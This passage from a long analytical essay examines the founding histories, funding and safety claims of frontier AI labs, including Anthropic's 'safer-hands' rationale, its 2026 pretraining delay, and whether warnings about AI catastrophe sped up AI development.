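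Amodei rejected part of this account in the Fridman interview. He said he did not leave over the Microsoft deal or commercialisation, and pointed out that he had helped to build and commercialise GPT-3. He said the real disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, with safety as more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". By 2026 he was blunter, asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

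The dates support him on the deal. It closed in 2019, and Amodei didn't leave until late the following year. In November 2019 Altman told the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research. Hao offers a version that fits both accounts. She writes that Altman's lack of transparency about the deal alarmed Amodei, as did his apparent habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement. Amodei could have accepted Microsoft's money and still stopped trusting Altman.

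Hagey and Jin describe a much more personal falling-out. In 2017 Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which Amodei considered close to treason. Later the Amodeis kept Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei got angry when Altman and Brockman, without telling him, arranged to meet Barack Obama. At a meeting in early 2020, Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. They could still have approached the board later, so their denial doesn't necessarily contradict Metz and colleagues.

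When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would need to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Both demands concerned power, but a person who thinks AI could end humanity has an unusually good reason to care who runs the lab, and can see an ordinary quarrel with a boss as a matter of human survival. Hao says Amodei saw Altman's behaviour this way.

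During his final weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which sell products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He put OpenAI in the first group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is better evidence than his interviews because he wrote it at the time. It suggests that he minded commercialisation more than he later admitted, and it shows that he had a particular kind of company in mind. The quarrels alone might have made him leave, but concern about risk probably explains why he founded a lab that called itself safer instead of going back to Google.

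### The safer-hands argument in full

Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet". Its reasoning, taken from *Claude's Constitution*, the *Core views* and Amodei's essays, runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. How dangerous it will be depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it.
3. Researchers can't learn to make the most capable models safe without having such models to work on.
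4. A lab needs commercial success to pay for those models and to influence other companies and governments.
5. So it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

The claim that safety research needs frontier models matters as much as the claim that AI is coming anyway, which critics usually attack. If safety research didn't need frontier models, the founders could have set up a research institute and never entered the race. *Core views* gives several reasons for the claim. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, only work with large models. And if advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models too.

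This is at best partly true of the labs' published research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nineteen were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network is computing. Delaney and colleagues note that improving these techniques doesn't require the largest models, and Anthropic's early successes in interpretability came from small language models. The largest group, 31 papers, was about human feedback. That research depends more on large models, but it also makes them more useful to customers.

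Amodei has since weakened the case for Anthropic being at the frontier early. In his September 2026 essay, he compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", but calls current models an almost endless gold mine. This contrast supports the idea that some problems only show up in very capable systems. But it suggests that Anthropic learned rather little about those problems from the models it raced to build in its first years.

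### Does a careful competitor make the race worse?

Each new lab hires researchers, buys chips and gives its rivals another reason to hurry. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race as well. The history of the labs fits this argument. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each distrusted an existing lab and thought they were adding a careful one, which brought the number of labs to three.

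In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RogerDearnaley imagines that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60% if another company does. On those odds Anthropic would be foolish to quit on its own, but they don't show that it was right to enter the field.

Suppose a new, careful lab has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system, and a good outcome is 20 percentage points more likely if it does than if a rival does. Its entry then raises the overall chance of a good outcome by a third of 20 points, or nearly 7. If the extra competition also makes every lab hurry, and this lowers each lab's odds of a good outcome by 10 points, the overall chance falls by about 3 points, even though the new lab is the most careful. To break even, the new lab's example would have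 to improve its rivals' odds by 5 points.

Amodei answers the objection by arguing that Anthropic does improve its rivals. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and in the November essay he insists that it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that competitors can adopt, and its practices attract recruits, which pushes other companies to match them. Being in the lead increases this influence and also speeds up the field, but he says Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall.

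There is some evidence that other companies copy Anthropic's safety commitments. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Amodei says that the White House accord then called for similar steps across the industry. But companies may be copying only what is easy to adopt. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", so matching them wouldn't make anyone safe.

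Mowshowitz also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still influence others to improve their safety practices, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could have kept part of the benefit while adding less to the race. Amodei would presumably answer that adding less to the race wouldn't justify the lost influence. Nobody can check that trade-off because, although rivals adopt safety practices in public, no record shows how many months competition from Anthropic may have cut from their schedules.

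### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter later that month. In April he described plans for an AI that would seek the truth above all, and suggested that an AI which wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are an interesting part of it. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but that a pause didn't seem realistic. Much like Anthropic, he reasoned that if advanced AI was going to be built anyway, a safer developer should build it, and he saw himself as that developer. xAI also took on Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser.

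Musk may have signed the March 2023 pause letter to hold back competitors while he caught up. He had no frontier model at the time, so a pause would not have required him to stop training one. But he had been warning about AI for years, and someone who sincerely wanted a pause and gave up on getting one might also have started an AI company.

xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, and the following year it built one of the world's largest AI computing centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading rivals usually publish with a new model, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX took the company over in early 2026. Anyone who trusts himself more than his competitors can use the safer-hands argument, and it puts no lower limit on how careful he has to be.

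Sutskever had tried to restrain OpenAI from inside. In November 2023 he and three other members of its board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the following month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and would sell nothing until it had built one, so that commercial pressure couldn't rush the work.

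Safe Superintelligence's plan drops Anthropic's claim that a safe lab needs customers. It doesn't avoid the race altogether, because the founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By the end of 2025 the company had released no product, and Gross had left for Meta. Sutskever had become less sure about working in seclusion, and now thought it important for people to see powerful AI arrive gradually. By then the company had added far less to visible competition than xAI, but it had drawn scarce researchers and a great deal of money into trying to build the most dangerous version of the technology.

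### Once they reached the frontier

A company's stated worries matter less than what it gives up because of them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but used it for safety research and didn't release it to the public. Anthropic may have missed the chance to launch the first mass-market chatbot as a result, though nobody knows whether the early Claude would have been good enough. It avoided starting a race in chatbots but joined the one OpenAI started, deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

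Some critics say Anthropic's leaders promised more restraint than this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that they repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, and then released models that did, such as Claude 3 Opus. The *Core views* contains no such promise. It warns against speeding up dangerous technology, but also against letting careful researchers fall far behind. It is harder to establish what the leaders said in private. In any case, Anthropic had reached the frontier by 2026.

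The clearest test so far of whether leaders who worry about risk behave differently came in November 2026. Amodei announced in his essay that month that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is about 2% of the staff Andrew Trask counted in July, but probably a much larger share of those who train models.

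Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median delay of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimated delay is so short largely because Anthropic hasn't stopped its research and can keep improving its methods while the big training run is on hold.

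Both assessments could be right, because Amodei was describing how much the delay might hurt Anthropic against its competitors, while Lifland was asking how much extra time it gives the world. Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. He estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

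The sacrifice was probably modest as well. Customers kept their existing models. Eleven days before the essay, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would spend the delay on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Someone else replied that employees would probably expose a fake delay. The outside evaluators may eventually be able to check whether a delay is real.

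Anthropic was not the only lab to stop a training run that year. In July Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Anthropic's November delay, by contrast, didn't follow an incident. Anthropic's earlier slowdowns had not satisfied outside critics either. When the company announced temporary changes of pace around the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

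Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. After it suggested a global mechanism in June for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he doubted the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The November delay is some evidence against this, since a company going at full speed wouldn't have postponed its most important training run. But Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

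Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he hasn't said what would convince him. *Core views* acknowledges that the worst cases might look just like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a lab that waits for clear evidence before stopping may get it only after building a dangerous system.

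## Whether the labs would have been built anyway

Anthropic's argument for existing starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. If that was already true in 2010, the people who warned about AI can't have brought it much closer, however many founders they inspired. If it was false, they may have helped produce the technology they feared, as some of them now believe.

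### Habryka's claim

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, the forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. In March 2023, Lightcone closed its Berkeley office for people working on catastrophic risks. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which Habryka published with his colleague Ben Pace, he writes that the ideas and communities around AI safety played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks they had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that powerful AI is arriving much sooner than it otherwise would have. He would feel better about a world without the three labs, though he calls himself quite uncertain.

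He worries about more than the founding of labs. He also thinks talk about AI safety got people excited about AGI, and that those who learned of the danger mostly sped up instead of hesitating. He suspects that safety researchers' work on human feedback removed an obstacle to selling AI, which drew in a great deal of investment. That work could have had a large effect even if no advocate had ever inspired a founder.

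Habryka acted on his doubts by closing something he had built, which is a reason to take them seriously. But he published them soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. By then he had lost trust in much of his community, and he admits that some of his gloom may come from feeling alienated as it grew more professional. People who are disillusioned with a movement can be as biased as its loyal members, and may exaggerate its harms.

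Habryka's main evidence is that people worried about AI have been responsible for a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI. That doesn't establish how much they sped it up, because others might have made the same progress soon afterwards. He also raises the possibility that his community attracted intelligent people who were open to strange ideas and would have been good at AI anyway, but he thinks this somewhat less likely. Other people who know the community well have guessed, without calculating, that the speed-up was anywhere from six months to five years or more.

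### Altman's remark and Cowen's approval

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman posted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduces the post. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when few respectable people would discuss the subject, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. According to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), Yudkowsky had said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created, so the compliment could easily have been a taunt.

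Yudkowsky's introduction of Hassabis to Peter Thiel supports the part of Altman's taunt about DeepMind. The part about OpenAI has less support, because Altman's 2015 proposals to Musk don't mention Yudkowsky. The claim that Yudkowsky made many people interested in AGI is plausible but almost impossible to measure. Even if Altman was right on all three points, that wouldn't establish what the people Yudkowsky influenced would have done without him. Altman also had a reason to favor this account, since a critic who helped start the race is in a weaker position to complain about it.

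In Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, the economist Tyler Cowen quotes Habryka's claim, calls the movements' influence remarkable and offers them "Kudos". He argues that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from progress in AI, because few people would care about safety without that progress. He cites Anthropic, which was then raising $5 billion to compete with OpenAI, as an example of the result.

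Cowen also thinks that warnings speed up AI by giving national security officials more influence over it. He says these officials "own" the subjects of existential danger and foreign threats, much as a political party can "own" pensions when voters trust it more on them. The more people talk about doom, the more control he expects the officials to gain, and he doubts the advocates will like how they use it. This prediction is about governments and could come true even if no founder had read Yudkowsky.

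Cowen's agreement adds little evidence about the past, because he took the history from Habryka and didn't test it. It does show that someone can accept the claim without sharing Habryka's regret.

### What companies were buying in 2012

The commercial boom in neural networks began with an image-recognition contest that had nothing to do with fear of catastrophe. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, a network that identified objects in photographs far better than its competitors. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, explains that neural networks had needed more data and cheaper computing. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford supplied the data with ImageNet, an enormous collection of labelled photographs that she began planning in 2006. The chipmaker Nvidia supplied the computing by releasing software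 in 2007 that let programmers use its graphics chips for much more than video games. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of these chips in his bedroom at his parents' house.

Someone else would probably have achieved the same result soon. In 2011 DanNet, a similar network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests, also using graphics chips. But Hsu adds that DanNet won on smaller datasets and didn't change the field. A method can work for some time before anyone tries it on a problem that convinces other researchers. Sutskever pushed for the attempt on ImageNet because he believed that neural networks would improve with more data, a belief he held four years before he helped found OpenAI.

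Companies reacted within months. Hinton and his students formed a company, DNNresearch, and in December 2012 held the auction that helped persuade Hassabis to sell DeepMind. The bidders were Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu, according to 3M. Google won. *Idealists, Big Tech, and AI* (Hackford, 2021) gives the price as $44 million for Hinton and two colleagues. DeepMind was the only bidder with a founder known for warning about extinction, and it dropped out early. Without DeepMind, the auction would probably have ended much the same way.

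By the end of 2013 Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, to run a new research centre. Amazon had also set up a lab, with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore (Braun 2014). Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that Google had attracted Hinton by offering to let him run "models that are 100 times bigger than anyone else's". So Google was using scale to recruit researchers well before OpenAI existed. In the New York Times in 2016, Lewis-Kraus described an arms race for AI talent among Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu, with some starting salaries in seven figures.

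Habryka could accept all of this. These companies wanted better photo search, speech recognition, translation and advertising, and they might have gone on building separate products for years. DeepMind and OpenAI were unusual because they spent heavily on general systems before they had any customers. In 2010 most scientists thought AGI was a subject for cranks, so a founder needed a reason to pursue it anyway. The risk literature offered one, because it described AGI as the most important subject in the world.

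But Google's ordinary commercial work also led towards general systems. In 2017 a group of Google researchers working mainly on translation invented the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. Google published the design, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. At a public talk in 2025, Hinton asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, whether the company regretted publishing it, and Dean said no (Jacobs, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*).

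The labs with worried founders probably made the most difference in the next step, making language models enormous. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. By the following spring, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea had each announced models with about 200 billion. Neither company had any apparent interest in preventing extinction, yet both matched GPT-3's size in about a year. But they had seen that GPT-3 worked, and without that example they might well have waited longer to spend the money. A year is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best guess for how much sooner this step happened because of OpenAI.

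### Labs with other origins

Google Brain, Google's main neural-network group, began in 2011. Dean, one of its founders, wrote his 1990 undergraduate thesis on training neural networks across many processors, a decade before the Singularity Institute opened. Another founder, Andrew Ng, later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun, who built Facebook's lab, has also dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity.

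The Chinese lab DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought thousands of AI chips before he started the lab, and he has said that curiosity about AGI drives the work. Three French researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris to make efficient models that anyone could download.

The table compares these four with four labs whose founders cited catastrophe among their motives. "Time to the frontier" is the time from a lab's founding to its first language model that came close to the best of its day. Which model that was is debatable in several cases.

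| Lab | Founded | Fear of catastrophe among the founders' motives? | Stated aim at the start | Time to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Yes, for at least one founder | AGI | 11 years (Gopher, 2021) |
| Google Brain | 2011 | No | Neural networks at Google's scale | 7 years (BERT, 2018) |
| Facebook's lab | 2013 | No | Major advances in AI | 6 years (RoBERTa, 2019) |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Yes | Advanced AI that benefits humanity | 3 years (GPT-2, 2019) |
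| Anthropic | 2021 | Yes | Safe and reliable AI | 1 year (first Claude, 2022) |
| xAI | 2023 | Yes, mixed with rivalry | Understanding the universe | 2 years (Grok 3, 2025) |
| Mistral | 2023 | No | Efficient, open models | 1 year (Mistral Large, 2024) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | No | AGI | 1.5 years (R1, 2025) |

A lab's founding date predicts how quickly it reached the frontier much better than its founders' motives do. The four labs founded since 2021 each took two years or less, whether or not their founders feared extinction, because they could hire experienced people and copy published methods. DeepMind took eleven years, but that figure is misleading because it spent most of its first decade on games and science rather than language.

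The labs differ more in their stated aims. Of the five oldest, DeepMind and OpenAI talked most openly about AGI, and both had founders who worried about it. Meta didn't announce AGI as its goal until January 2024. This partly supports Habryka, but some people had that ambition without the worry. Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the brain produces intelligence and build machines on the same principles, and he doesn't believe that AI threatens human survival. Numenta never reached the frontier, so his example doesn't show that such ambition would have succeeded without the warnings.

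### Why eight labs can't settle it

On the strict definition, all three of today's frontier labs have roots in labs whose founders worried about catastrophe. If someone picked three of the eight labs in the table at random, the chance that all three would come from the worried group is 1 in 14. This is weaker evidence that worried founders matter than those odds suggest. Google DeepMind is a merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, so it belongs in both groups. Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models at OpenAI, so the two companies' success has a common cause. The table also leaves out the labs that failed.

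The labs' foundings influenced one another. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind and Google, and Anthropic's to OpenAI. In *AI 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in early 2023 that Musk was about to start a company to compete with OpenAI, which Musk had founded to compete with Google. Facebook opened its lab while it and Google were bidding for the same few researchers. DeepMind and Google Brain are probably the only two labs in the table that started independently. One had a founder who feared extinction and the other didn't, and one case of each is too few to estimate a rate.

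DeepSeek and Mistral are limited evidence that frontier labs would have been built without warnings about AI catastrophe. Their founders didn't need fear of AI to motivate them, because OpenAI had already shown what to build and that people would pay for it. If the warnings helped create OpenAI, they also indirectly helped create its imitators. Google Brain is much better evidence that a frontier lab can arise without the warnings, since it began before OpenAI existed and before DeepMind had shown anything in public.

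### Cheaper computing

Even if the warnings brought the first AGI labs forward by five years, they may have brought today's systems forward by less, because labs that started later would have made up some of the time as computing became cheaper. Nvidia developed its chips for games, and demand from gamers would have kept driving improvements for a while whatever happened in AI. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, a lab that starts five years late can repeat an early training run for a quarter of the original price. More companies can afford to try it, and the first to succeed can quickly move on to much larger models.

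If the labs had started later, how much lost time they could make up would depend on what had been holding AI back. If the obstacle was mostly computing power, they could catch up fast. If progress required a series of discoveries, each dependent on the one before, cheap chips wouldn't let them skip any steps. There is some historical evidence for both. AlexNet combined old ideas with new chips and data, while the Transformer was a new design that took years of further research to exploit.

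The argument from cheaper computing probably works well for a delay that began in 2010 but less well for one that began in 2022, because the labs themselves have since changed the market for chips. After ChatGPT, they and their backers spent so much on computing that Nvidia's sales of AI chips grew far larger than its sales to gamers. Without them, that money would not have gone into better chips and new factories so soon.

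People who accept this argument disagree about whether an early start was bad. If AI's abilities would otherwise have risen later but more suddenly, the early start may have given safety researchers more time to study weak systems before strong ones arrived. People who think researchers can learn little from current systems about controlling superhuman ones would have preferred the extra years of a later start.

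### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the warnings led to the founding of one lab, and that without them a similar lab would have appeared either at the same time, with probability *p*, or two years later. The warnings then brought the founding forward by an expected (1 − *p*) × 2 years.

The warnings brought the lab forward by an expected 1.4 years if *p* is 0.3, 0.6 years if *p* is 0.7, and 0.2 years if *p* is 0.9.

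Nobody has measured *p*, so someone impressed by the Hinton auction might set it at 0.9, while someone impressed by Hassabis's difficulty in finding an investor might set it at 0.3. This difference alone would make their answers differ by a factor of seven, even if they agreed on every fact about the labs' histories. The two-year delay is also a guess, but changing it would leave the ratio between their answers the same. A four-year delay would double both answers, and if cheaper computing made up half the lost time, both would halve.

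The probability that a lab would have been built anyway surely differed from lab to lab. It was probably lowest for DeepMind, because in 2010 hardly anyone would fund an AGI company. By 2015 six large companies were competing for AI researchers, and by 2021 GPT-3 had shown what a large language model could do. But a low probability for DeepMind means only that the warnings brought forward an AGI company, since AlexNet and Google Brain were developed independently of DeepMind. It is also impossible to estimate the acceleration for each lab separately and add up the results, because without DeepMind, Musk and Altman might never have felt the need for OpenAI.

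Better evidence about *p* may exist in private files. Investors may have kept pitches from AGI start-ups that they turned down between 2010 and 2015, and Google may have records of proposals for larger language models that its managers rejected. Many such near misses would suggest that a substitute was close, but a small number would be harder to interpret, because existing labs can deter new ones. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman defended one of the company's moves partly because it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". If he was right, OpenAI has prevented the founding of some labs that might have replaced it.

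A high *p* would also leave open who would have been in charge. Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Google Brain and Facebook's lab would most likely have led the field. They might have reached the same capabilities at nearly the same time, but under people who thought extinction far-fetched. The warnings could therefore have greatly affected who built frontier systems while barely changing when they arrived. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, but LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not.

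## Investors, and the claim that warnings are marketing

Founders who feared AI still needed someone to pay for the computers. A few of their backers gave or invested money partly because they shared that fear. Critics of the labs think companies talk about catastrophe to attract money.

### Jaan Tallinn and DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, has funded both warnings about AI and the labs that build it. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a centre at Cambridge University that studies existential risk. According to *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), he also gave money to Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

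His stake in DeepMind was small. By his own account, he did not invest in the first round, in which Peter Thiel bought half the company. His fund joined the next two rounds and ended up with about 1%, worth roughly $6.5 million at the price Google paid in 2014.

Sources disagree on whether fear led Tallinn to invest in DeepMind. Kahn writes that Tallinn first became concerned through his experience as an early investor in the company, but Tallinn has said elsewhere that Yudkowsky's essays persuaded him before DeepMind existed. Kahn gives the same order of events for Elon Musk, who by other accounts heard Hassabis's warning before he invested. Kahn may have simplified the sequence for both men.

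### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance through the partnership, which it expected to bring more benefit than the money itself.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI mattered for a while. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant made up about a fifth of its donations. Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in the year of the grant, which replaced half of that money by providing $10 million a year.

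But OpenAI's leaders had already concluded that they needed billions. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than thirty times what Open Philanthropy had given. Fear of a competitor was enough to justify the investment. A month before it, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. His email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

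The board seat may have had a more lasting effect than the money. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. She was among the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and she lost her seat when he returned.

### Hoffman's billion

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to regain some independence from Google. In 2017 Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion for an independent DeepMind, far more than any donor worried about AI catastrophe had offered a lab. Google kept control of the company, so the founders never used the money. It would have paid for about one year of research at DeepMind's eventual budget.

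Hoffman is an imperfect example of a worried investor. He attended DeepMind's safety meeting at SpaceX and backed OpenAI, but he has mostly been optimistic about AI in public, and in 2022 he co-founded an AI company, Inflection, with Mustafa Suleyman. He seems to have cared more about who controlled the technology than about whether anyone should build it.

### Anthropic's first $704 million

Investors worried about AI catastrophe mattered most at Anthropic. Tallinn led its first round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested. So did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who probably had more conventional reasons.

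In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, of which about $500 million came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its affiliates. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist who said he was making money to give it away, and his foundation had listed AI among its main concerns that February. He also invested in many companies that had nothing to do with catastrophe, so he may have expected a profit as well. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding FTX's customers, whose deposits had helped pay for his investments, including the one in Anthropic, without their knowledge.

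Without FTX's $500 million, Anthropic might have spent most of 2022 with much less money but would probably have survived. Ordinary venture capitalists were already funding language models. Cohere, whose co-founder had helped invent the Transformer, had raised about $165 million from them by February 2022. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3 and could probably have raised a similar sum. A venture fund would have been much less likely to invest $500 million before ChatGPT existed, but Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic late in 2022.

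The source of the money may have mattered as much as the amount. Anthropic kept its first version of Claude off the market in 2022, and a venture fund might have been less patient with that decision.

| Date | Lab | Backer | Amount | Did fear of catastrophe motivate the backer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | DeepMind | Tallinn's fund | About 1% of the company | Probably |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | Yes |
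| 2017 | DeepMind | Hoffman | $1 billion, promised only | Unclear |
| July 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft | $1 billion | Probably not |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn and others | $124 million | Yes, for several of them |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | FTX and its affiliates | $500 million | At least partly |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | Microsoft | About $10 billion | Probably not |
| Autumn 2023 | Anthropic | Amazon and Google | Up to $6 billion | Probably not |
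| May 2026 | Anthropic | Private investors | $65 billion | Probably not, for most |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Buyers of its first public shares | $81 billion | Probably not, for most |

The funding rounds of 2021 and 2022 now make up about 0.3% of the money Anthropic has raised. The company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, which brought in another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

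That percentage understates their importance, because the company had to survive until 2023 for Amazon and Google to invest in it. Much of the early money would probably have gone to charities otherwise, rather than to another AI developer. This is the clearest case of attraction in the financial record. It lasted about two years, and after ChatGPT's release no frontier lab depended on investors who feared its product.

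FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and an Abu Dhabi state fund was among the main buyers. The money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. But by then, investors with no known interest in AI safety were willing to replace those who worried about it.

Tallinn came to doubt the strategy. He said in 2023 that having a safety-focused lab was good, but that starting another lab was also a form of proliferation.

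### The charge that warnings are marketing

After the warnings of September 2026, several writers argued that AI companies were talking about extinction to help their business. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their product could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI generate press coverage and impress investors, and sees the companies' damage to the environment as the greater threat. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that a warning can also advertise the technology's power, which could be true even of a completely sincere warning.

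Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the practice "criti-hype", a word the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that repeats a technology's hype. As evidence, Jones lists failed predictions. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg promised that people would soon live and work in the metaverse, and Musk expected a man on Mars by now. These examples are a good reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts. But all three men were promising something pleasant, so the examples don't show that frightening people sells software.

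The most detailed version of this claim concerns regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who agreed in New York in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives do the reverse and use talk of future harms to obscure present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023 and then didn't pause. By that September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of the statement on extinction, and soon afterwards she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

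Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. No AI company organised the March letter, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind didn't sign it. Kayser-Bril also says that earlier government documents, including American ones from 2016, never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. Yet the White House's main report on AI that year described a future in which humans could be "extinct at worst". The report concluded that such distant worries should have little influence on policy, so he's right that officials took the idea much less seriously then. But this doesn't show that the companies changed officials' minds, because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and people outside the companies had spent several years lobbying.

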